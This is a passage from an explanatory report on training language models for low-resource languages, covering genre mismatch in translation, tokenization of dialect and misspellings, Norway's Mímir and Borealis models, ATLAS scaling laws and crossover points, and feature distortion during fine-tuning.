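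Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has one of the largest Wikipedias by number of articles, but the near-copy filter removed 80% of its 6.1 million. The Dutch Wikipedia, which GPT-NL could not use, lost 35%. The Yorùbá edition lost almost 60% of its 33,819 articles as exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "Reference". However, 113 of the languages with the least data were in the best of four quality groups, and Tatariya and colleagues suspect that dedicated moderators are the reason. Models trained on the filtered text mostly did as well as or better than models trained on all of it.

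Translation is another source of artificial text. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) checked 889 articles on a fixed list of concepts for signs that a bot or Wikipedia's translation tool had produced them. It flagged 13.3% of the articles overall and 41.5% of those in Swahili. It flagged only 13% of the Vietnamese articles, although the near-copy filter had removed 58% of that edition. The two figures are compatible, because the list of concepts leaves out the thousands of near-identical stubs that the filter caught.

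### From scripture to everyday text

Translation experiments show most clearly what a model misses when it is trained on text from one of these genres. BLEU, a common translation score, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a system's output shares with a human translation. A variant, spBLEU, compares sequences of word pieces instead.

Khiu, Toossi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Machine Translation Performance on Low-Resource Languages*, analysed earlier experiments with mBART, a multilingual model. The experimenters had fine-tuned it to translate from English into five South Asian languages, using either the Bible or official text (government documents for Sinhala and Tamil, and a news corpus for the other three). They tested each version on both genres and on FLORES, a standard test with sentences in the style of Wikipedia. These are the spBLEU scores after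 fine-tuning on 25,000 sentence pairs:

| Language | Bible-tuned, on Bible | Bible-tuned, on official text | Bible-tuned, on FLORES | Official-tuned, on Bible | Official-tuned, on official text | Official-tuned, on FLORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 28.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 34.3 | 14.2 |
| Gujarati | 28.5 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Hindi | 32.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 35.5 | 17.0 |
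| Sinhala | 38.5 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 47.0 | 11.3 |
| Tamil | 31.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 38.2 | 9.0 |

Models tuned on either Bible text or official text fail almost completely on the other genre. On FLORES, however, the models tuned on official text score several times higher than the Bible-tuned ones. Tuning on 1,000 pairs of official text gave a higher FLORES score than tuning on 25,000 Bible pairs in four of the five languages, and the same score in Kannada.

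Khiu and colleagues then compared how well several factors predict the score. To measure how much the training text differs from the test text, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

and it is zero if P and Q are identical. This divergence had a correlation of −0.92 with the translation score, while the number of training pairs had a correlation of only 0.25. Similarity of genre was therefore a much better predictor than quantity of data.

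The amount of training data still matters within a given pairing of training and test genres. When Khiu and colleagues looked at each pairing separately, such as Bible-tuned models tested on official text, a formula based only on the number of training pairs predicted scores with a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with about 13 when the pairings were combined. But all the training sets had between 1,000 and 50,000 pairs, so these experiments can't show whether a very large religious corpus would be enough.

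*A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* (2022) fine-tuned M2M-100, a multilingual translation model, on religious text and compared its BLEU scores on religious text and news. For Ghomálá', a language of Cameroon with only 8,000 training sentences, the score was 95.5% lower on news than on religious text. Swahili had 872,000 training sentences, and its score was still 69.3% lower. Nigerian Pidgin had the smallest drop, 59.3%, with just 23,000 sentences, but it is very close to English.

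The translation errors sound biblical. The translation of a Luganda sentence about the world's first novel referred to "a full scroll of the first in all the earth". The translation of a Bambara sentence about a political transition that rested on three pillars mentioned grasshoppers instead of pillars.

A small amount of text in the right genre can improve translation considerably. For each of three language pairs, M2M-100 fine-tuned on 2,500 news sentences beat a model trained from scratch on news plus a larger amount of religious text. The news sentences also helped on other genres. Fine-tuning on Igbo news raised the score for translation into Igbo from 2.8 to 19.9 on FLORES and from 1.0 to 10.3 on religious text. In the other direction, the effect on religious text was mixed, and the score for translation from Hausa fell from 6.4 to 3.8.

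Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025), in *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, tried the same remedy without a pretrained model. They trained translation systems from scratch for Kiriol, the Portuguese-based creole of Guinea-Bissau, on about 36,000 passages from the Bible and the Jehovah's Witnesses' magazine. On 1,000 everyday sentences from a dictionary, these systems averaged 4.23 BLEU. Adding 300 to 600 other sentences from the dictionary raised the score by 4.0 to 6.7 points. Repeating the 600 sentences five times worked best, and repeating them ten times was worse for most language directions. (How much a model can gain from repeated text matters most for training from scratch in general.)

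These gains are inflated because the added sentences came from the same dictionary as the test, so the systems were partly learning the style of one book. A native speaker who rated samples for accuracy and fluency saw hardly any difference between systems trained with and without the added sentences. Rowe and colleagues suspect that both were still too poor for the improvement to be noticeable.

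Differences in genre can reduce translation quality even within the Bible. Setiawan and colleagues worked on Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers and very little digital text beyond a New Testament. They fine-tuned a multilingual translation model on the New Testament and tested it on Genesis. Its spBLEU fell from 25.19 on the New Testament to 7.66 on Genesis. The share of words in the English source text that were missing from the training vocabulary rose from 8.1% to 25.9%, and the model often repeated itself endlessly when the input contained an unknown word. Adding 1,011 sentences from a Dhao grammar book to the training data made no difference.

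A broad model did help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model from Google, had no command of Dhao and scored 2.98 when it translated unaided. Setiawan and colleagues then gave it the smaller model's poor draft, a Dhao word list with more than 2,000 entries, and around 137 example sentences that shared words with the source. The corrected translations scored 19.88. Compared with the smaller model's score on the New Testament, the result was within a point on chrF++, which measures matching characters, but more than five points behind on spBLEU. Genesis is also a fairly easy test, since Gemini was almost certainly trained on it in many other languages.

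Passages in the prompt did little to help SILO's narrow English model. Gemini could use them much better, even in a language it had to learn from the prompt. This in-context learning is one of the abilities that developers get from broad pretraining and would struggle to get by training only on a New Testament translation.

Broad training data is less useful if it includes little of the target language. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) compares text-to-speech systems, some trained on Bible recordings and others already pretrained. EveryVoice, one of the Bible-trained systems, got the best ratings on Bible text but did worse on Wikipedia and conversational sentences, where Gemini held up better overall. In the low-resource languages, however, EveryVoice held up better than Gemini on these new genres. This evidence is thin because people rated only 20 utterances across ten languages.

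### Small models for single languages

Developers can also train a small model on one language instead of using a multilingual model. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *Goldfish*, did this for 350 languages. They trained 1,154 models from scratch, each with its own tokenizer, on between 5 megabytes and 1 gigabyte of text. The largest models have 125 million parameters. To make the amounts of text comparable, they corrected for the number of bytes each language takes to express the same content. Khmer, for instance, takes 3.91 times as many bytes as English.

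*Goldfish: Monolingual Language Models for 350 Languages* measured how much probability each model gave to the second half of a FLORES sentence after reading the first half. Scoring the half-sentence as a whole avoids the distortion that differences between tokenizers cause in perplexity per token. Goldfish models beat all four larger multilingual models on 98 of 204 languages. They beat MaLA-500, which has 10 billion parameters, on 111 of 175 shared languages, but beat XGLM 7.5B, which concentrates on fairly well-resourced languages, on only 2 of 30.

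The multilingual models' training data explains a lot of this. One version of XGLM was trained on over 7,000 times more Norwegian than Quechua, although Quechua has more native speakers. BLOOM's 1.61 terabytes of training text included 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language of Ghana with 8.1 million native speakers. Chang and colleagues also built a baseline that uses simple counts to predict each token from only the one before it. It beat BLOOM's 7.1-billion-parameter model on 20 of 46 languages. These models covered many languages, but their training data included hardly any text in some of them.

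Goldfish models are also good at grammar, as the average accuracies on four kinds of test show:

| Test | Chance | Goldfish (124M parameters) | Gemma 3 (1B) | XGLM (1.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 50.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 62.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 25.0 | 28.2 | 22.7 | 28.2 |
| Everyday cause and effect | 50.0 | 55.1 | 59.7 | 57.6 |
| Choosing the right story ending | 50.0 | 52.3 | 58.5 | 56.2 |

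On the three reasoning tests, Goldfish models are close to chance, but the multilingual models are not far above it and sometimes fall below it. So the table can't be used to separate the effect of narrow data from that of small size. Gemma's lead on the last two tests hints that some reasoning may carry over between languages, as Chang and colleagues suggest.

A model can write fluently even when it has very little factual knowledge. In one sample output, the English model trained on a gigabyte of text continued "Goldfish are" with "a species of fish that are found in the sea". The grammar is passable, but goldfish live in fresh water.

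The perplexity results may slightly overstate how well the Goldfish models perform. FLORES sentences resemble Wikipedia, which makes up much of the available text in many small languages, so for those languages the test is close to the training data. A low loss on FLORES doesn't show that the same model could handle text messages.

### Dialect, spelling and script

Even when the genre is familiar, people write the same thing in different ways. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) distinguishes variation in vocabulary ("lift" or "elevator"), spelling ("u" for "you") and word order ("I gave her the ball" or "I gave the ball to her"). Many speakers of languages with their own script also type in Latin letters on their phones, and bilingual speakers mix languages within a sentence. A Hindi speaker might write "kal office jaana hai" for "I have to go to the office tomorrow",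 which is romanised Hindi with the English noun "office".

Standard cleaning can remove romanised text. The script filter that Tatariya and colleagues used deletes every character outside a language's official scripts. This is sensible for Wikipedia, where foreign characters are often left over from a bad translation, but the same rule would delete every romanised word from Hindi chat messages.

Lombard has no standard spelling. Writers choose among at least nine systems, depending on where they live and what they prefer, and the choice largely follows the dialect. Signoroni and Rychlý estimate that 91% of the genuinely Lombard examples in HPLT use the western systems and 3% the eastern ones. They estimate that CulturaX is 98% eastern, but nearly all of that is the bot-written articles about towns and stations, so a model has almost no human-written eastern text to learn from.

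The usual test wouldn't reveal the problem either. About 15% of the Lombard sentences in FLORES+, the current version of FLORES, use an eastern spelling system. If a translation system scored 30 on western sentences and 10 on eastern ones, its average would be about 27, and it would seem to work reasonably well for Lombard. The test can also underrate a system, because BLEU counts exact matches and a correct translation gets a low score if the reference translation uses a different spelling. Rowe and colleagues similarly doubt that an earlier Kiriol test set, which uses non-standard spelling, is a good guide to performance on standard Kiriol.

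Carefully spelled text can differ from a model's training data. Yorùbá uses accents and dots to distinguish words, but earlier work that Tatariya and colleagues cite found that the Yorùbá Wikipedia often lacks them. A model trained on it could do worse on a properly edited book that includes these marks than on a hasty message that omits them.

### How tokenizers handle unfamiliar spellings

Spelling determines which tokens a model's network receives. A common type of tokenizer starts with single characters and joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in its training text. It repeats this thousands of times and stores the joins. To split a new word, it applies the same joins in the same order.

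A tiny example tokenizer has six joins, in this order: b+e, c+a, u+s, us+e, ca+use and be+cause. The table shows how it splits four ways of writing "because" and how many tokens a tokenizer that uses only bytes would need.

| Spelling | Tokens | Number of tokens | Number of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | because | 1 | 7 |
| bcause | b, cause | 2 | 6 |
| becuase | be, c, u, a, s, e | 6 | 7 |
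| cuz | c, u, z | 3 | 3 |

The cost of an error depends on where it falls. Leaving out the first "e" preserves the useful piece "cause", while swapping two letters in the middle breaks nearly everything up. A real tokenizer knows tens of thousands of pieces and would usually find longer fragments than these, but it breaks words up for the same reason. Tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is therefore higher for dialect and careless spelling than for the edited text on which someone trained the tokenizer. (A bigger vocabulary lowers fertility but has its own costs, which matter most to developers who start from scratch.)

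Splitting a misspelt word into fragments makes the sequence longer, which takes more computation, but the fragments' weaker associations are probably the bigger problem. A model represents each token by a list of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers mainly when the token occurs. The numbers for "because" reflect thousands of sentences in which one thing explains another. A stray "c" or "u" has appeared in fragments of many unrelated words, so its numbers hold almost no information about reasons. Later layers have to work out the word from the sequence of letters. They can learn to do this from examples, but a corpus of scripture and edited news contains very few misspelt words.

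A byte-level model, which reads single bytes, avoids the sudden change from one token to six. The misspelling "becuase" contains the same seven bytes as "because" with two swapped, so a small error remains a small change in the input. Many standard tokenizers also start from bytes, which lets them represent any character, but they then join the bytes into larger pieces, so the same problem occurs with misspellings.

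Working with bytes helps much less when the script changes. In Latin letters, people write the Hindi word नहीं ("no") as "nahin", "nahi" or "nhi". These spellings resemble each other but share no bytes with the original. Whatever tokenizer a model uses, it can connect them with the Hindi-script word only if it has seen both in similar contexts.

The African translation experiments include a direct comparison of the two designs. mT5 uses a standard tokenizer and ByT5 reads single bytes, and both have 580 million parameters. After fine-tuning on a few thousand news sentences per language, these were some of their BLEU scores for translation from English or French:

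| Target language | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bambara | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| Luganda | 3.0 | 12.1 |
| Tswana | 3.4 | 14.7 |
| Hausa | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| Swahili | 25.1 | 24.4 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 34.1 | 30.1 |
| Average of 16 languages | 7.2 | 10.9 |

ByT5 has a large advantage in Bambara, Luganda and Tswana, none of which was in either model's pretraining data. It has no advantage in Swahili, which was in both models' pretraining data, or in Nigerian Pidgin, whose words mostly look like English. One would expect this pattern if a tokenizer built for other languages was breaking up words in the unseen ones. The test used edited news, so it is only indirect evidence about typing errors and dialect. ByT5's vocabulary of a few hundred bytes also needs almost no parameters, which leaves more of its 580 million for the rest of the network.

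Continued pretraining on African languages raised mT5's average from 7.2 to 8.5 and ByT5's from 10.9 to 11.5, slightly narrowing the gap between them. The best model in *A Few Thousand Translations Go a Long Way!* was M2M-100, which averaged 15.4. It has a standard tokenizer and only 418 million parameters, but it was pretrained on translation.

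## Training from scratch compared with starting from a broad model

The African translation models differed in design as well as in pretraining data, so we can't tell from their scores how much broad pretraining helps. A cleaner test is to train two models of the same design on the same local text, starting one from random weights and the other from a broad base model. The Mímir project in Norway ran such a test in 2024.

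### The Mímir experiment

Mímir was mainly a study of copyright, in which researchers worked with the National Library of Norway and rights-holders to find out how much publishers' books and newspapers improve a Norwegian model. They first collected text that was already public: Wikipedia, web pages from HPLT and CulturaX, code, openly licensed government reports, and public-domain books and newspapers. A second corpus added the publishers' copyrighted material. Even the first corpus was far more varied than SILO's law-heavy one, because it included general web pages.

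The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on each corpus, starting some from random weights and others from Mistral 7B, a broad base model. They trained all the models for the same number of steps and compared them on 28 tasks that covered a wide range of skills.

The models that started from Mistral were generally better than those trained from scratch, and the publishers' text made less difference to them. The effect also depended on genre. Adding newspapers raised performance by 6.37%, while adding fiction lowered it by 1.40%.

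The result for fiction is small enough that it may mean little. It also depends on what the tasks measured. Novels contain a lot of dialogue, some of it in dialect, and tests of knowledge or summarising don't measure how well a model handles it. A developer who dropped fiction because of this result could be removing one of the few edited genres that contain informal speech.

### Two explanations for the smaller gain

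The publishers' text may have mattered less to the Mistral-based models simply because they had trained on more text in total, and each additional document usually helps a model less than the one before it. The models trained from scratch got the same number of training steps in Norway, but Mistral had already trained its model on a very large corpus.

The other possibility is that Mistral's training data, which has not been published, includes some of the same Norwegian newspapers and books, or web pages that quote them at length. In that case, the Mistral-based model "without" publishers' text would still have trained on some of it.

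These explanations have different consequences for other languages. If the benefit comes from the total amount of text, starting from a broad model can partly replace local text, even in a language that the base model hardly knows. If it comes from overlap, the base model had already been trained on local text, and a language with little text online would benefit much less.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by adding Norwegian text that Mistral can't have been trained on, such as newspapers printed after the base model's release or old ones that nobody had put online. This text should help both kinds of model about equally if overlap is the explanation, but should still help the Mistral-based models less if the total amount is the explanation.

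Mímir measured skill across a range of tasks, which is related to robustness but not the same. Its researchers did not exclude a whole kind of text, such as dialect or medical records, from the Norwegian corpora and then test the models on it. Starting from a broad model improved results on many tasks, but the experiment can't show how much of that advantage would remain on input unlike anything in the Norwegian training text.

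### The National Library's models

The National Library of Norway has since built its own models by adapting Google's Gemma 3. In May 2026, it released Borealis, a family of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on Norwegian instructions and answers (National Library of Norway, 2026). NbAiLab's *borealis-4b*, a model description from the Library's AI laboratory, estimates that the fine-tuning took about 0.015% of the computation used in the original training of Gemma 3 27B.

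Every size of Borealis comes in an "open" and a "full" version. The full version was trained on about 10,000 additional tasks, all of which involved writing headlines and opening paragraphs for newspaper articles. The full models were slightly better on some measures. The National Library of Norway expected larger differences once it could use the newspapers in pretraining.

In the Library's evaluation, Borealis was strongest on tests of Norwegian language and knowledge, instruction following and safety. The original Gemma remained strong on several general measures. NorMistral, another Norwegian model, built from a Mistral model, remained very strong on some translation tasks and some tasks in Sámi, a group of languages spoken in northern Scandinavia. Its developers had continued its pretraining on a corpus that was about half languages of Norway and a third other Scandinavian languages.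 The May version of Borealis was only fine-tuned, so its weaker Sámi results may be due to a lack of Sámi text rather than the choice of base model. For each test, the Library reported the best score from prompts with zero to five worked examples, which makes every model look a little better than it would with one fixed prompt.

The Library launched the next set of models on 10 August 2026. According to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*, this was the first time developers had used copyrighted Norwegian newspapers to both pretrain and fine-tune models for Bokmål and Nynorsk, the two written standards of Norwegian. The government compensates the newspapers.

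NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, which followed on 21 August, describes the corpus in detail. The preview starts from Gemma 4 and goes through continued pretraining before fine-tuning. The Library repeated text in the smaller languages to give them more weight:

| Language | Millions of words before repetition | Millions of words in the mixture | Newspapers' share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
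| Bokmål | 24,311 | 24,311 | 13% |
| Nynorsk | 1,112 | 11,121 | 29% |
| Danish | 4,636 | 4,636 | under 0.1% |
| Swedish | 2,467 | 2,467 | under 0.1% |
| English | 2,419 | 2,419 | under 0.1% |
| Northern Sámi | 42 | 137 | under 0.1% |
| South Sámi | 2.5 | 25 | 2% |

The corpus is fairly broad by the standards of most small languages. Two large web collections supply 62% of its words, and about two thirds of the English part is program code and mathematics. But newspapers make up a much larger share of the Nynorsk part than of the Bokmål part, and every Nynorsk document appears ten times. A model for Nynorsk users therefore has less variety to learn from than the total of 11 billion words suggests.

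The corpus is also somewhat out of date. The licence covers newspapers only up to a year before a model's publication, and the preview's text ends on 1 January 2025, almost twenty months before the preview was released.

NbAiLab's description of the preview includes no test scores, so we can't tell from it whether pretraining on newspapers brought the larger gain that the Library expected. A higher average score also wouldn't show how well the model serves users whose writing differs from newspaper text. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* (2026), from the organisation that supplies the computing power, reports that its chief executive opened her remarks with a ninth-grader who would soon ask a chatbot for help with homework. Such a pupil may ask about fractions in dialect and misspell half the words, in a message unlike most newspaper articles.

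The choice of base model has drawn criticism on other grounds. In *Norge betalte for teksten, men grunnmodellen er Googles* ("Norway paid for the text, but the base model is Google's"), Nygård-Hansen (2026) calls the models an important step towards Norwegian control of AI, but argues that they also show how far the country still is from real digital sovereignty.

### How much a token of text is worth

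Mímir compared the two routes at one model size and one amount of training. A scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data, can extend the comparison to other model sizes and amounts of training. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) fits one for multilingual training. It reports 774 experiments with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using a web collection in more than 400 languages. Its measure of loss corrects for differences between vocabularies, which avoids most of the tokenizer problem.

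The basic formula is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to their experiments. Larger models reduce the second term and more text reduces the third, both with diminishing returns.

Longpre and colleagues replace D with "effective data", which counts tokens from different languages at different rates:

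D_eff = S(target language) + Σ τᵢ · S(helper language i) + τ_other · S(all other languages)

Each τ is a transfer weight. A weight of 0.4 means ten tokens in a helper language reduce the loss as much as four tokens in the target language. Longpre and colleagues got the best fit by choosing as helpers the three languages that appeared most often alongside the target language in the training mixtures, rather than choosing its close relatives.

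The function S discounts repetition. If the corpus has U different tokens and the model trains on D tokens from it, then

S = D, if D ≤ U

S = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ], if D > U

The first pass over the training data counts in full, and each later pass counts for less. The constant λ determines how fast the value of repetition declines.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10 billion tokens of a small language and repeats them four times, with λ set to 0.5. The developer also uses a related language and a general mixture of other languages.

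| Text | Different tokens | Tokens in training | Value after repetition discount | Transfer weight | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target language | 10 billion | 40 billion | 25.5 billion | 1 | 25.5 billion |
| Related language | 30 billion | 30 billion | 30 billion | 0.4 | 12 billion |
| Other languages | 200 billion | 200 billion | 200 billion | 0.05 | 10 billion |
| Total | 240 billion | 270 billion | | | 47.5 billion |

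The model trains on 270 billion tokens, but they are equivalent to only 47.5 billion tokens of new text in the target language. The foreign text still makes the third term of the loss about a fifth smaller than it would be with the local text alone, if β is 0.39, the value Longpre and colleagues fitted for Hindi.

More repetition would add very little, because with these values the target-language text can never be worth more than 30 billion tokens. If the developer instead found another 10 billion tokens of new text and kept the local training at 40 billion, the value of the target-language text would rise from 25.5 to 35.7 billion. At this λ, the Library's ten passes over its Nynorsk text would be worth about as much as one pass over three times as much new text, though the true λ for Nynorsk could be quite different.

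The formula also makes the first explanation of Mímir's result more plausible. Suppose publishers' text adds 10 billion effective tokens. With the same β, a model that already has the equivalent of 140 billion tokens gains only about a fifth as much from them as a model that has 40 billion. A broad start could therefore make a model less sensitive to new text even without hidden overlap. The formula doesn't rule out overlap, though, and the transfer weights come from training on several languages at once rather than one after another.

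Separate weights for the helper languages improve the predictions. On language mixtures that Longpre and colleagues kept out of the fitting, the full formula explained 82% of the variation in loss, compared with 66% without those weights.

### Which languages help each other

To measure transfer directly, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the target language alone and another on equal parts of the target language and a second language. They noted the loss that the single-language model reached after 42 billion tokens, then counted how many tokens the bilingual model needed to match it:

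transfer score = (2 × 42 billion − tokens the bilingual model needed) / 42 billion

A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens has trained on 42 billion in the target language, the same number as the monolingual model. The second language has neither helped nor hurt, so the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the bilingual model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets, which should help developers who start from an English-heavy model. But Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language tested. Script mattered more than language family. The average score was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones. Bad pairings did less harm to larger models.

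If training on one language helps with another, the reverse may not be true. Across all language pairs, scores in the two directions were almost uncorrelated (−0.11), although pairs with the same script and family were more symmetrical. The researchers trained bilingual models for only a minority of the pairs and estimated the other scores from how an existing multilingual model changed when they trained it further on a single language.

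### Where training from scratch overtakes adaptation

*ATLAS* directly compares training from scratch with starting from a multilingual model. Longpre and colleagues trained multilingual models on a trillion tokens in 420 languages, then continued training them on one language at a time. They compared the results with models trained on that language from random weights.

At 2 billion parameters, the adapted multilingual model was ahead at first in all eight languages plotted. The model trained from scratch caught up after between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. For the same computation, adaptation usually gives the lower loss below about 144 billion tokens, and training from scratch usually does above about 283 billion. This comparison counts only the developer's own computation, not what someone else used to train the multilingual model.

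Longpre and colleagues don't know why the languages differ. English crossed over soonest, which is surprising because the multilingual model had been trained more on English than on any other language.

The crossover, where training from scratch catches up with starting from a broad model, comes later for larger models. The fitted rule for the computation needed to reach it is C = k · N^1.65, where N is the number of parameters. *ATLAS* prints two values of k, 1,113,708 and 10,283,128. With the usual approximation that computation equals 6 × parameters × tokens, the smaller value puts the crossover for a 2-billion-parameter model at 206 billion tokens, in the middle of the measured range. The larger value puts it at 1.9 trillion, so it is probably a mistake. With the smaller value, a 7-billion-parameter model like Mímir's would cross over at about 470 billion tokens.

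Few countries have that much text. The web collection behind *ATLAS* has 363 billion unique tokens of French and 705 billion of Russian, but only 7.9 billion of Hindi and 0.77 billion of Swahili. To reach even 144 billion tokens, a developer would have to repeat the Hindi text 18 times and the Swahili text 187 times. The crossover rule does not account for the falling value of repeated text, so for most languages developers could have enough compute to reach the crossover but would lack the text.

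The National Library's decision to adapt looks sensible by this measure. *NbAiLab/nb-gpt-gemma4-26b-a4b-instruct-aurora-2604-pre* (2026), a page from the model-hosting company Featherless, says that continued pretraining on the new Norwegian corpus took about 90 billion tokens. The Gemma 4 model has 26 billion parameters but uses only 4 billion for any one token, and it is hard to say which figure the rule should use. The crossover would be about 320 billion tokens with the smaller figure and 1.1 trillion with the larger one, both well above 90 billion. The second estimate is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 8 billion parameters. Gemma is probably also a better starting point than the multilingual models in *ATLAS*. Google trained its predecessor, Gemma 3 27B, on 14 trillion tokens, according to NbAiLab.

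Training from scratch lets a developer choose the tokenizer. In *ATLAS*, models with a vocabulary built for one language needed less computation to reach a given loss than models with a shared multilingual vocabulary, especially in English. A large vocabulary keeps more words whole, but each entry needs its own parameters. With the 64,512 entries used in *ATLAS*, these make up 7% of the parameters in a 2-billion-parameter model and 39% in one with 107 million, roughly the size of the Goldfish models. In a small corpus, many entries will also occur too rarely for the model to learn much about them.

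### Why the crossover doesn't settle robustness

Longpre and colleagues measured the crossover on familiar text. They held out a random part of their web collection as a test set and trained on the rest, so the training and test sets contain the same kinds of pages in about the same proportions. Their other test set was an earlier version of FLORES. Neither test set closely resembles text messages in dialect or instructions to fill in a table.

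The formula does not account for genre. A billion tokens of court rulings add as much to effective data as a billion tokens from across the web. Two corpora with the same effective data get the same predicted loss, even if one contains only newspapers. Min and colleagues' results with SILO show how wrong such a prediction could be for product reviews.

Still, the crossover would be a good place to measure robustness, because the two models have the same loss on familiar text there. Those losses cancel out, so the robustness gap is the difference between the models' losses on unfamiliar text. Suppose both score 0.80 bits per byte on Norwegian web pages, and on forum posts in dialect the model trained from scratch scores 1.20 and the adapted one 1.05. The gap would be 0.15 bits per byte, all of it due to the starting point.

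The adapted model might not do better on such a test. Training on hundreds of billions of tokens of local text may have made it lose some of its earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting, and the model trained from scratch may have a tokenizer that splits dialect words better. But a lower loss on web pages is not enough reason to switch to training from scratch at 283 billion tokens. The adapted model, despite its slightly higher loss, might be more useful to someone who needs help with mathematics or an English contract.

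### One broad model for a whole region

A developer can also train a regional model from scratch, using text from more than one country. TildeOpen, from the Latvian company Tilde, covers 34 languages. Other examples are OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B and the smaller MORENA. As with a national model, the developer can control all of the training data, but has many more sources to draw on.

Sharing a model has a cost that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. A network has limited capacity, so each new language can make it worse at the others. Longpre and colleagues measured this by training models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, always in equal parts, and fitted another version of their formula:

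L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, D is now the amount of text per language, and L∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The estimate of φ was 0.11, which is positive, so more languages require a larger model. The estimate of ψ was −0.04, which is negative, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present.

To cover four times as many languages without a higher loss in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. If the same rule holds from one language up to TildeOpen's 34, the shared model would have to be about 2.4 times as large as a single-language model and train on 13 times as much text. Training it would take about 31 times as much computation as training one single-language model, only slightly less than training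 34 separate ones.

The saving in text matters more than the saving in computing power, because smaller languages lack text. Each language would need only about 38% as much of its own. A Latvian developer can rent more computing power, but the supply of Latvian text is limited. The estimate assumes that every language contributes equally and ignores repetition, so it is probably too optimistic for the smallest languages in a group, whose text a developer would have to repeat many times to match the amount of German or French.

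Whether a regional model is also more robust depends on how well it applies what it learned in one language to another, which the formula can't represent. If the Latvian part of a corpus has no recipes but the Polish part has thousands, the model might learn enough about recipes from Polish to handle one in Latvian. Gemini's results in Dhao show that a capable model can apply what it learned in other languages to a new one, but Gemini had a word list to work from and far broader training than a regional project can afford.

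A developer who adapts Gemma gets the results of its original training at almost no cost. A developer who trains a regional model from scratch has to pay for it to learn mathematics, program code and general knowledge. The extra parameters the regional model needs for the other 33 languages also make every answer more expensive, even for someone who writes only in Latvian.

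## What continued training on one language erases

Adapting Gemma is worthwhile only if the model keeps its mathematics, code and general knowledge. Continued pretraining on Basque or Norwegian changes the same weights that store those abilities, and nothing in the new text corrects changes that damage them. Some adapted models lose almost nothing, while others that predict text in the new language just as well struggle to work out from examples that they should pick the largest of three numbers.

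### How fitting familiar inputs spoils unfamiliar ones

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically how fine-tuning can damage a good pretrained model. In its analysis, a feature extractor B turns the input x into a short list of useful features, and a final layer v, called the head, combines them into a prediction. In the simplest version both parts are linear, so the prediction is vᵀBx. B comes from pretraining, while the head starts with random or zero weights.

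If the correct answer is y, the squared error is (vᵀBx − y)², and training follows these gradients:

gradient for B = 2(vᵀBx − y) · v xᵀ

gradient for v = 2(vᵀBx − y) · Bx

The first gradient contains xᵀ, so training changes B only along directions that occur in the training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of them, xᵀu is zero and the features Bu do not change. But the head v multiplies the features of every input, so changing v also changes the predictions for u, and no training example corrects those predictions.

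Suppose a model has to estimate how many minutes a proofreader needs for some pages of news and some pages of recipes, where every page takes 20 minutes. Pretraining has produced a single feature that gives both kinds of page a weight of 3, so B = (3, 3). Equal weights are exactly right here because both kinds take the same time. The head is one number, starting at 0, and the training data contain only news.

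If training changes both parts in very small steps, the two gradients keep b₁² − v² constant, where b₁ is the weight for news. Here the constant is 3² − 0² = 9. Training stops when v · b₁ = 20, which happens at b₁ = 5 and v = 4. The weight for recipes, b₂, is still 3.

| | b₁ (news) | b₂ (recipes) | v | Minutes per news page | Minutes per recipe page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
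| Training the head only | 3 | 3 | 6.67 | 20 | 20 |
| Training everything | 5 | 3 | 4 | 20 | 12 |

Both methods fit the news perfectly, but full fine-tuning gets the recipes badly wrong because it has destroyed the correct knowledge that the two kinds of page take equally long. This is an example of feature distortion. If the developer trains the head first and everything else afterwards, the error on news is already zero when the second stage begins, so B does not change.

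In the general linear case, Kumar and colleagues prove that full fine-tuning has some error on unfamiliar inputs throughout training, even if the pretrained features are perfect, so stopping early doesn't eliminate the error. They assume good features, a poorly initialized head, and test inputs that lie outside the training data.

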